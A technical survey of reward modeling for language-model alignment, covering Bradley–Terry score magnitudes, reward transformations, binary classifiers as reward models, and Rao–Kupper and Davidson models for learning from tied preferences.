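The Bradley–Terry loss does not necessarily supply the right magnitudes. Its score gaps are the log-odds of a choice, so they measure how reliably annotators pick one answer over another, which can be very different from how much better that answer is. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, nearly everyone will choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The loss therefore assigns both improvements a similar gap.

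Large gaps between scores are especially doubtful. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A reader would think them about equally good. But their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3, and with β at 1 the optimal policy multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by ten. A learned reward model is also unlikely to estimate such a difference accurately.

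The way developers build a dataset can also set the gaps. When the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources, Pukdee and colleagues show that the best-fitting score is

r = log(p₊ / p₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the answer under the source of chosen and the source of rejected answers. If a developer takes all the chosen answers from a strong model and all the rejected ones from a weak model, the score measures how much more likely the strong model was to write the text. A harmless habit of phrasing that only the strong model has could then raise the score more than a correct argument does.

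In Bradley–Terry's favor, choice frequencies do determine the gaps in utility, up to a common scale, if annotators' biases are logistic with the same spread for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum object that a dataset usually contains only one label per pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. This objection is weak, because a network pools evidence across similar pairs. They also report that the preference strengths they measured do not follow a logistic curve, but Bradley–Terry requires only that annotators' biases on a given pair follow a logistic distribution. The true gaps can vary from pair to pair in any way. Their point about spelling and medicine is harder to answer, because even with unlimited data, how much annotators agree doesn't measure how much a difference matters.

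Without an assumption about noise, comparisons cannot determine how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum prove this with two policies, one better on the first of two prompts and the other better on the second. Two developers could agree on the better answer to each prompt and still prefer different policies, because they weigh the prompts differently. Their comparison labels would be identical, so any algorithm that uses only those labels must choose the wrong policy for one of them.

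The same problem arises when a policy has to choose a strategy before it knows what a question requires. Suppose that checking its work lowers its score from 1 to 0.9 on two questions out of three, and raises it from 0 to 1 on the third. Not checking wins two of the three comparisons, but checking has the higher total score, 2.8 against 2. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove more generally that, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, the trained policy can fall short of the best one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They expect the limit to matter most for reasoning, where backtracking often looks untidy but occasionally corrects the answer. The theorem covers the worst case and does not establish how large the shortfall is on ordinary tasks.

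Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring how much a preference matters by asking labelers what they would pay to replace one answer with another. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and took roughly 6–10% longer than for plain choices. In one test they compared toy models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. A variant of DPO that fits the payments by squared error favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the variant produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and ordinary DPO 51.1%. Weighting each case by the stated payment raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The variant changes the loss as well as the labels, but the results are consistent with payments carrying information about importance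 that choices lack.

Magnitudes may also help a model learn the order itself. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an annotator who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B. We can then infer that B beats C without comparing them directly. The paper also proposes measuring magnitudes separately from order, by correlating the absolute gaps in true utility with the absolute gaps in learned score. For the three pairs in the example with cubes, this correlation is only 0.61, although the order is perfect. The measure requires the true utilities, which are known in simulations but generally not for real preference data.

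### Replacing the magnitudes

Several groups keep the Bradley–Terry reward model and change its scores before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues start from a definition of success. They call an answer good if annotators would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and they want the policy to write as the starting model would if it produced only good answers. Because the KL-regularised optimum multiplies starting probabilities by an exponential of the reward, this goal fixes the reward as the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good:

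u = log σ(r − r_reference)

Well below the reference, u rises almost one for one with the original score, but above it u quickly flattens. The answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time now differ by a factor of 1.01 instead of ten. Training therefore concentrates on poor answers, and the policy has less to gain from exploiting errors in very high scores.

The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer beats its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, but the transformed scores put the balanced answer ahead by a factor of 1.8. In tests with a small PaLM 2 policy, Wang and colleagues got higher win rates at a given KL divergence with transformed rewards than with raw ones.

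This remedy needs more than the right order, because it uses the reward model's estimate of the probability that an answer beats the reference. Balashankar and colleagues propose a method that needs only the order. For each prompt, they sample 100 answers from the starting policy and replace a new answer's score with the share of those answers that it beats. Any increasing transformation of the original scores gives the same shares, so the method would treat the true rewards and their cubes alike, and it would work equally well with scores from an ordinary classifier that ranked answers correctly. PPO with these percentile rewards gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than rival methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a similar one on summaries. The win rates came from a larger reward model that matched human preferences 76% to 78% of the time.

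Using percentiles as rewards still sets the size of the gaps between answers, and the best sizes depend on how the policy is used after training. When Balashankar and colleagues planned to sample four answers from the trained policy and keep the best, they did better with a steep exponential of the percentile. This raised win rates over the best competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries. The annotators' preferences had not changed, so the most useful gaps cannot depend on the answers alone.

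*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward magnitudes in GRPO with ranks. The top answer in a group gets an advantage of 2, the bottom answer gets −2, and the others are spaced evenly between them. The stated reason, repeated in *G3PO* (2026), is that models trained on comparisons are better at ranking answers than at measuring their absolute quality. With three answers, the true rewards and their cubes both give advantages of −2, 0 and 2. On summaries from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's output to GRPO's in 52% to 61% of comparisons at matched training steps. For chat, the range was 46% to 59%. The policy trained with GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

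Part of this gain may come from larger steps rather than from the use of order. With the groups of eight that Choi and colleagues used, the squared advantages average 1.71, compared with 1 under GRPO, so the new method takes larger steps at the same learning rate. They predict from their own analysis that it moves away from the starting policy faster. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, or giving GRPO equally large advantages, would separate the effect of the ranks from that of the step size.

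Ranks also don't show when two answers are nearly equal. If three answers score 5.00, 4.99 and 0, GRPO gives the first two advantages of 0.71 and 0.70 and the third −1.41. The rank method gives them 2, 0 and −2, so it strongly reinforces one of two nearly equal answers and does not reinforce the other. Annotators mislabel near-ties most often, so their order is the least reliable part of the ranking.

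## Can an ordinary binary classifier replace the Bradley–Terry loss?

If a reward model mainly has to rank answers, an ordinary binary classifier might be enough. Such a classifier sorts single items into two classes, as a spam filter does with email. Sun and colleagues propose training one to tell preferred answers from rejected ones and using its confidence as the reward. They compared this with the Bradley–Terry loss in more than 12,000 training runs.

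### Training on single answers

A developer splits each of the usual preference pairs into two training examples, labels the preferred answer 1 and the rejected answer 0, and discards the record of which answers were paired. Any classifier can then learn to predict the label from a prompt and one answer. The classifier computes a score s, called the logit, and the sigmoid σ(s) estimates the probability that the answer belongs to the preferred class. After training, the developer drops the sigmoid and uses s as the reward.

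The two answers from one pair contribute

loss = −log σ(s_chosen) − log(1 − σ(s_rejected))

Each term of the classification loss contains only one score, so the loss trains the model to score preferred answers above zero and rejected answers below zero. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose the preferred answer scores 5 and the rejected one scores 3. The order is right, so the Bradley–Terry loss is only 0.127, and its gradient pushes the scores apart with a magnitude of 0.119 on each. The classification loss is 3.06, almost all of it from the rejected answer, whose score it pushes down with a gradient of magnitude 0.953.

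Sun and colleagues justify the method with a union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of two events is no more than the sum of their chances. A classifier that puts the preferred answer above zero and the rejected answer below zero has also ordered the pair correctly. A misordered pair must therefore contain at least one misclassified answer, which gives

P(pair misordered) ≤ P(preferred answer misclassified) + P(rejected answer misclassified)

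The paper states the inequality for the probability of being right, but the method needs it for the probability of error. The stated version is true but unhelpful, because raising an upper limit on success doesn't guarantee any success.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a more direct link between the losses. Write a for the preferred answer's score and b for the rejected one's. The classification loss is the logarithm of

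(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(b − a) + e^(−a) + e^b

and the Bradley–Terry loss is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right. The other two terms are positive, so the classification loss is always larger, and a low classification loss guarantees a Bradley–Terry loss at least as low.

### What the logit measures

Given enough data, the best possible classifier outputs the share of its comparisons that an answer wins, across all opponents. Sun and colleagues call this the marginal probability of winning, and for answers to one prompt it is the Borda score. If P is that probability, the classifier's logit is log(P/(1 − P)).

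The classifier's logit rises with the true reward if all answers to a prompt are compared with the same opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, answer y beats answer z with probability σ(r_y − r_z), which increases with r_y for every z. The average of this probability over the same set of opponents therefore also increases with r_y.

If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and each meets the other two equally often, the best answer wins 73.1% of the time against the second and 88.1% against the third, or 81% overall. Because no answer meets itself, each faces slightly different opponents. Giving each answer an extra match against an equally good one makes the opponents identical, lowers the best answer's win rate to 70% and leaves the ranking unchanged.

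| True reward | Win rate against the other two | Logit | Win rate with an equal added | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.19 | −1.42 | 0.30 | −0.87 |

The order is right in both cases, but the gaps depend on the pool of opponents, and neither pool reproduces the true gaps of 1. When every response faces the same opponents, the logit never rises faster than the true reward, so the scores are usually compressed. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but in KL-regularised reinforcement learning compressed scores move the policy less for the same penalty β.

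The example also shows how loose the union bound is. The best classifier misclassifies 19% of the best answer's labels, 50% of the middle answer's and 19% of the worst answer's. With these error rates, the bound allows the classifier's ranking to disagree with the annotators on up to 59% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The ranking actually disagrees with 22% of their choices, the lowest rate any ranking can achieve.

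Sun and colleagues also relate the logit to the Bradley–Terry reward through Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Write u = e^r for an answer's strength. Its chance of beating an opponent of strength v is u/(u + v), which is convex in v. Averaging over opponents therefore gives P ≥ u/(u + E[v]), and rearranging gives

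s ≥ r − log E[e^(r_opponent)]

The last term is the same for every answer with the same opponents. In the second half of the table it is 1.31, so by the inequality the three logits are at least 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. These bounds are correct, but the order of the scores follows from the averaging argument, because lower bounds alone can't establish it.

When all pairs of answers to a single prompt are equally common, both losses have the same target, which is to rank the answers by win rate. A classifier would therefore also put B first in the earlier example where 55% of raters prefer A, so it doesn't solve the problem of annotators with different tastes. Any advantage has to come from how well each loss works with limited data or a limited network.

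### Unequal opponents

Bradley–Terry has a clear advantage when some answers face stronger opponents than others. Suppose a developer pools comparisons of answers from two language models. The strong model's two answers have rewards of 3 and 2, and the weak model's have rewards of 1 and 0. Each answer faces the other answer from its own model in 90% of its comparisons and an answer from the other model in the remaining 10%.

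The strong model's second answer wins only 32% of its comparisons, while the weak model's first answer wins 68%. A classifier trained on these labels will rank the weak model's answer higher, although its true reward is 1 and the other's is 2. More labels won't fix this. The Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true gaps because it includes the opponent in every comparison. In practice, the classifier's error may be smaller if it can't distinguish the two models' writing, but it can't correct for the opponents because they aren't in its input.

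A related problem arises when the preferred answers all come from one source, such as a strong model, and the rejected ones from another, such as a weak model. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's ideal logit is the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two sources. Pukdee and colleagues derived the same log-ratio for Bradley–Terry with independent sources, so switching losses would not help. If a phrase appears in half of the strong model's answers and a twentieth of the weak model's, the phrase alone can add log 10, or 2.3, to the reward.

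In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), Sun and van der Schaar tried to learn a reward from examples of good answers, with no preference labels. They fine-tuned a smaller model on GPT-4's answers, then trained a classifier to tell the model's outputs after fine-tuning from its outputs before. They warned that a classifier trained to tell GPT-4's answers from the smaller model's could learn verb choices or formatting peculiar to GPT-4. The outputs before and after fine-tuning differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed, so the classifier's logit estimates how much more likely fine-tuning made an answer.

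This choice gave the highest win rates and scores of the three they tried, as measured by gold reward models. They also compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on human preference pairs. Each model selected answers, and GPT-4 judged them. The classifier's selections won 42% of comparisons and lost 23% on harmlessness, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. The two reward models differed in training data as well as loss, so the result mainly shows that a classifier can learn a useful reward without human preference pairs. PARED, a newer method introduced in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), also learns its reward by training a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own outputs.

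### The 12,000-run comparison

Sun and colleagues used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, along with a version of each fine-tuned on GPT-4 demonstrations. The prompts came from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, each of which has about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Every model generated ten answers to each training prompt and 500 to each test prompt.

Gold reward models served as the annotators and labelled a pair correctly with probability σ(k × gap), where the gap is the difference between the gold scores and k represents skill. Raising k from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong labels from about 38% to 5%. The number of labelled pairs ranged from 5,000 to 40,000.

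All the reward models took the same input, an embedding of the prompt and answer computed by a frozen Gemma 2B. Two were small neural networks of identical shape, one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and the other with the classification loss. The third was a classifier made of many decision trees, built with the LightGBM library. Each reward model scored 500 answers to every test prompt, and the gold model measured the improvement from choosing the highest-scoring answer.

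The experiments cover every combination of base model, dataset, method of choosing pairs, noise level, number of labels, reward model and random seed, for a total of 12,960 runs. This is thorough, but the runs are far from independent because they share two main datasets and five seeds per setting.

The published conference version by Sun and colleagues gives the error rates and describes the pattern at each noise level:

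| Annotator skill k | Wrong labels, Harmless | Wrong labels, Helpful | Result with 40,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Classifiers generally better |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Classifiers generally better |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Classifiers generally better |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | Bradley–Terry better or level |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Bradley–Terry better or level |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | Bradley–Terry better or level |

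The paper's main conclusion is that classifiers generally do better, but this rests on the default setting of k = 1, in which nearly a third of labels are wrong. In the experiments that varied the number of labels, which also used k = 1, classifiers were ahead at every dataset size and improved more consistently as labels were added. Sun and colleagues reached the same general conclusion from extra runs on the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets.

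It is unclear which half of the table applies to human annotators. The InstructGPT labelers' error rate, estimated earlier at about 16%, is close to the 14% setting, where Bradley–Terry matched or beat the classifier. The study tested no settings between 14% and 28%. Noisier labels would favor the classifier.

The size of the advantage is also hard to judge, because Sun and colleagues chart the results as gold reward, which has no natural unit, and don't give an average difference between the losses. In a plain-language account of the work, Sun, Shen and Ton make a more modest claim than the paper's, describing the classifiers as comparable to Bradley–Terry in most experiments and better when labels are scarce or noisy.

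### Why noise might favor the classifier

The simulated annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, apart from the scale set by k, so the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry loss held. The loss still did worse than the classifier in noisy settings. Unequal opponents did not disadvantage the classifier, because each pair in the standard runs consisted of two random answers from the same language model. The difference in performance must come from learning with limited data.

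The classifier's labels are noisier than those used with the Bradley–Terry loss, although Sun and colleagues argue that the classifier has a less noisy target. Their reason is that an answer's chance of winning varies less when averaged over opponents than it does against each particular opponent. But that variation is the signal a reward model has to learn, and a target that never varied would be useless. Half of all answers have the label 1, so the labels have a total variance of 0.25, and whatever the target doesn't explain is noise. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the noise variance is 0.166 when the model is given the opponent, as with Bradley–Terry, and 0.188 when it isn't, as with the classifier.

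Overfitting may be a better explanation. The classification loss compares every score with a fixed zero, which could give the network less freedom to fit wrong labels. But the experiments didn't isolate this effect. Sun and colleagues used one configuration for all their neural networks and stopped training when validation results no longer improved. They note that tuning would probably improve performance, so a Bradley–Terry network with stronger regularisation might close the gap.

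### Trees, frozen embeddings and missing tests

Gradient-boosted decision trees can be trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues incorrectly write that Bradley–Terry leaves a neural network as the only viable choice, and they count compatibility with decision trees as an advantage of classification. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the gradient of the loss for every example, and the Bradley–Terry loss provides such a gradient for each answer. XGBoost has a pairwise ranking objective that applies a logistic loss to score differences, and LightGBM includes LambdaRank, a version that gives extra weight to pairs that matter more for the ranking.

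Convenience is a fair argument for the classifier, since a developer can use almost any existing software without grouping answers into pairs. But the study includes no trees trained with a pairwise loss, so when the LightGBM classifier beats the Bradley–Terry network, the cause may be the trees rather than the loss. Only the comparison between the two neural networks isolates the effect of the loss.

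Frozen embeddings are a more serious limitation, because most developers fine-tune the language model underneath the reward score. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks on frozen embeddings with fine-tuned reward models. The small networks matched the fine-tuned models on the Harmless data, and did at least as well when labels were few or very noisy. On the Helpful data, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B did better, and it gained more from additional and more accurate labels. A fine-tuned model can also change its representation to suit the loss, so the losses might rank differently than they do on frozen embeddings.

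Frozen embeddings are appealing because they reduce the compute needed for training. With 10,000 training examples, LightGBM took eight seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Gemma 2B took well over an hour on a GPU. The same workflow could test many more losses, but the 2025 paper used it to reproduce research on averaging several reward models and did not repeat the comparison between classifiers and Bradley–Terry.

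The 12,000 runs used no human-labelled data, and none trained a policy on the learned rewards. Sun and colleagues explain that PPO would have required fine-tuning a separate language model for each setting. Their results support using a classifier for best-of-N, but they don't show whether its compressed scores would train a better or worse policy.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Preference datasets almost always compare two answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also tried pairing answers to different prompts. For example, an annotator might judge whether an answer about tax law helps its reader more than an answer about cooking helps a different reader. Both the Bradley–Terry loss and the binary classification loss can use these labels.

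Comparisons between answers to different prompts can be easier to label, because differences between the prompts add to the differences between the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that such comparisons raise the average share of correct labels if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape, and if annotators' accuracy rises with the reward gap at a diminishing rate. In one of their examples with normally distributed rewards, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt comparisons correctly. Comparing across prompts raises this to 72.5% if average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them.

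When a classifier is trained on comparisons between answers to randomly chosen prompts, all answers also face the same pool of opponents, so the logit rises with true reward across the whole dataset. When answers are compared only with others to the same prompt, the average win rate for every prompt is one half, whether its answers are all excellent or all poor.

In the experiments with 40,000 labels and k = 1, training on comparisons across prompts improved results for both losses. The gain was largest when the two answers to a prompt were similar. When Sun and colleagues used the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts did substantially better. The advantage shrank when they used the best and worst of the ten. Random pairs had average gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so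 the gain may matter for ordinary datasets.

Comparing answers to different prompts may be harder for people than for the simulated annotators. A gold model only subtracts two scores, whereas a person has to judge how good each answer is for its question and then compare the two judgments. If the gold model was trained only on comparisons within prompts, the relative level of its scores for different prompts is also arbitrary. In addition, some of the information in each label is about which prompts tend to receive good answers, which doesn't help with best-of-N.

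### Labels that never came in pairs

A classifier is the natural choice when the original labels describe single answers. An outcome reward model, for example, learns from solutions labeled right or wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled them by their final answers, and trained a model to predict whether a solution was correct. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. With this selection, a six-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

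These labels don't depend on an opponent, so unequal opponents cannot distort them. The classifier can also learn from a problem on which every sampled solution is wrong, while a Bradley–Terry model cannot, because there is no right solution to form a pair. Where both kinds of solution exist, the losses again have the same target. If a developer pairs a random right solution with a random wrong one, the result of Pukdee and colleagues and Bayes' rule give

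Bradley–Terry score = classifier logit − log(share right / share wrong)

up to a constant for the prompt. The subtracted term measures how easy the problem is and is the same for all its solutions, so with unlimited data and a flexible network both methods rank the solutions identically.

User reactions are another source of single labels. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the developers assembled a million examples, 10% of which had one. If the examples are otherwise representative, this oversampling adds about 4.7 to every ideal logit and doesn't change how answers rank. The developers used the model in reinforcement learning alongside a safety model and a helpfulness model trained on expert comparisons. So a company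 has used single-answer labels to train policies, but this doesn't show which loss is better.

A classifier trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can lower its loss by recognising the topic of the prompt, a problem that preference pairs avoid. For example, if a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts. Jung and colleagues correct for this by training a small second classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label is a thumbs-up. They weight each thumbs-down example by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up, so a disliked answer to a writing prompt counts for more and a disliked answer to a coding prompt counts for less.

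Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization, trains the language model directly, with DPO's implicit reward as the logit. Jung and colleagues found that plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO on ordinary preference datasets, using language models with 1.6 billion and seven billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. They attribute part of the difference to where zero falls on the reward scale. In the earlier example with scores of 5 and 3, subtracting 4 from both leaves the Bradley–Terry loss at 0.127 but cuts the classification loss from 3.06 to 0.63. During training, they therefore subtract from each reward the midpoint between the average rewards of liked and disliked answers.

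This shift improved the results for both models on both datasets, bringing the method roughly level with DPO, and ahead of it in two of the four combinations. A separate reward network can learn such an offset itself, so the poor result for plain cross-entropy is weaker evidence against classification reward models than against using the same loss in DPO. Jung and colleagues report that the full method, with both the shift and the weights, did better than the alternatives on three datasets in which liked and disliked answers came from different mixes of prompts.

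## How can a reward model learn from ties?

The Bradley–Terry and classification losses both need one preferred answer and one rejected answer, but annotators often find two answers equally good. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that 29.4% of the human votes in a public release from Chatbot Arena were ties. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, 17.0% of pairs had identical scores.

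A tie is evidence that two scores should be similar, which a choice between "chosen" and "rejected" cannot express. Ties occur mostly when two competitors are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of chatbots in the Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median pair tied in 11.4% of its votes, and the correlation between a pair's tie rate and its estimated winning margin was −0.575.

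### Forbidding, discarding and breaking ties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotation guidelines typically rule out ties. Annotators must then pick a winner even when they see no difference. If they choose at random, the label is noise. If they follow a faint impression that is right more often than not, the label is still useful, but the data doesn't record that the choice was close.

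Other developers discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the Llama 3 team, which dropped pairs with similar answers before running DPO, and the Qwen2 team, which kept only the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons, leaves out preferences close to zero. Discarding these pairs wastes paid labels and removes the examples that would teach a model to give two answers similar scores.

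A pipeline can also break ties by accident. The popular binarized version of UltraFeedback labels one answer as chosen in every pair, although the two answers have identical scores in 12.1% of pairs. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois give the same facts and both score 8.5. The "chosen" one differs mainly in word order and in a closing line stating 95% confidence, so a model trained on this pair learns to reward such details.

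### Two models with a third outcome

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended Bradley–Terry by supposing that judges can't detect very small differences. An annotator perceives the true score gap plus some logistic noise, and names a winner only if the perceived gap is larger than a threshold α. Anything smaller is a tie. With strengths p₁ = e^(r₁) and p₂ = e^(r₂), and with ν = e^α, this gives

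P(1 wins) = p₁ / (p₁ + νp₂)

P(2 wins) = p₂ / (p₂ + νp₁)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)p₁p₂ / ((p₁ + νp₂)(p₂ + νp₁))

According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Glenn and David had already added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960. The Rao–Kupper model is also the simplest of the ordered logit models, which can handle several grades of preference.

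Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a principle instead of a picture of the annotator. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between two options to depend only on their strengths, whatever other options are available. Allowing ties should therefore leave the ratio of wins to losses at p₁/p₂, and the Rao–Kupper model violates this. Davidson kept the ratio fixed and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

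P(1 wins) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂ + 2ν√(p₁p₂))

P(2 wins) = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ + 2ν√(p₁p₂))

P(tie) = 2ν√(p₁p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ + 2ν√(p₁p₂))

Some papers omit the factor of 2, which doubles their value of ν. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, which happens at ν = 1 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 0 for Davidson.

Two equally good answers tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) under Rao–Kupper and ν/(ν + 1) under Davidson. Chen and colleagues assumed that such answers tie half the time, so they set ν to 3 and 1 respectively. The models then agree at a gap of zero but differ at a gap of 2:

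| Model | Score gap | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 16.5 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 7.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 | 7.4 |

When two answers' rewards differ by 2, Davidson's model gives the stronger answer a ratio of wins to losses of e², or about 7.4, the same as Bradley–Terry. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) points out that this ratio stays the same however common ties are. Under Rao–Kupper, the weaker answer has to overcome both the reward gap and the tie threshold, so it wins much less often.

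In both models, the tie rate depends only on the gap between the scores, so two excellent answers one point apart tie as often as two useless answers one point apart. People may not judge answers this way.

### How a tie pulls two scores together

As usual, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label. Write d for the first answer's score minus the second's. If the first answer won, the losses are

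Rao–Kupper: log(1 + νe^(−d))

Davidson: log(1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2))

The Rao–Kupper loss for a win is simply −log σ(d − α), the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin of α. If the annotator called a tie, the losses are

Rao–Kupper: log(1 + νe^(−d)) + log(1 + νe^d) − log(ν² − 1)

Davidson: log(1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)) + d/2 − log 2ν

Both tie losses are lowest at d = 0 and rise equally in either direction, so gradient descent lowers the higher score and raises the lower one. With the settings above and a gap of 2, the gradient on each score has a magnitude of 0.67 under Rao–Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson. For very large gaps, the magnitudes approach 1 and 0.5. A mistaken tie label on two clearly different answers therefore distorts a Rao–Kupper model more than a Davidson model.

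At ν = 1, the expression inside the Davidson loss's logarithm is a perfect square, (1 + e^(−d/2))², so the loss for a win is exactly twice the Bradley–Terry loss at half the gap. The loss for a tie is the sum of the two Bradley–Terry losses for opposite labels, also at half the gap, minus a constant. A developer can therefore fit this Davidson model with ordinary Bradley–Terry code by counting each tie as half a win for each answer, then doubling the scores.

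### What Bradley–Terry learns when the ties are missing

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how forced choices distort a Bradley–Terry model. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick a winner at random whenever they would rather have called a tie. With unlimited data, the learned gap is then

learned gap = d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))]

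where d is the true gap. The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the gap, by up to log((1 + ν²)/2ν). For ν = 3 this limit is 0.51.

The same reasoning covers discarded ties and Davidson's model. If the true gap is 2 and equal answers tie half the time, Bradley–Terry learns these gaps:

| Treatment of ties | Annotators follow Rao–Kupper | Annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
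| Discard them | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Pick a winner at random | 1.61 | 1.00 |

If annotators follow Davidson's model, discarding ties loses data but introduces no bias. Picking a random winner for each tie halves every reward gap, which developers can offset in reinforcement learning by halving β. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the distortion is uneven. With random winners, very small gaps shrink by 25%, while a gap of 5 shrinks by 10%. None of these treatments changes the order of the answers, so the bias matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N.

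The bias from forbidding ties depends largely on the assumption that annotators choose at random when they would otherwise call a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model, an annotator who calls a tie still perceives some difference, but it is below the threshold. If forced choices followed the sign of that difference, the overall probability of choosing the first answer would be σ(d), which is Bradley–Terry with the correct gap, and forbidding ties would cause no bias. Human annotators probably fall between these two cases.

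To test the analysis, Liu, Ge and Zhu generated a random reward function, labeled pairs with the Rao–Kupper model, and trained two identical networks, one with each loss. As expected, the tie-aware network estimated the reward gaps more accurately. Its average error was smaller by 0.021 at ν = 2 and by 0.035 at ν = 10, though the improvement at ν = 10 is tiny compared with the theoretical limit on the bias, which is 1.62.

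They also propose a correction for datasets that contain no tie labels. At each training step, they solve the formula for the true gap that would have produced the model's current gap, and put this larger gap into the Bradley–Terry loss. As they describe it, the correction works in the wrong direction, because training stops when the enlarged gap matches the annotators' choices, which leaves the model's own gap smaller than it would be without the correction. If the true gap is 2, the model learns a gap of 1.28 with the correction and 1.61 without it. Applying the formula to the model's gap, so that the loss receives a smaller value, would recover the true gap.

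The method still did better than plain DPO in their experiments. With a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on Anthropic's preference data rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at ν = 5. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decisive comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2. Better-calibrated gaps can't explain these gains, since the correction leaves the best-fitting order unchanged and makes the bias worse. A simpler explanation is that the correction at ν = 5 multiplies small gaps by 1.8, which in DPO amounts to raising β from 0.1 to 0.18. A plain DPO run at β = 0.18 would have tested this.

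The final experiment required tie labels, but no suitable human dataset was available, so the researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two answers in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553, both far below the rates in UltraFeedback and the Arena. The researchers then trained Pythia on subsets with different shares of ties. The tie-aware version's win rate over plain DPO rose with the share of ties and was highest when every pair was a tie.

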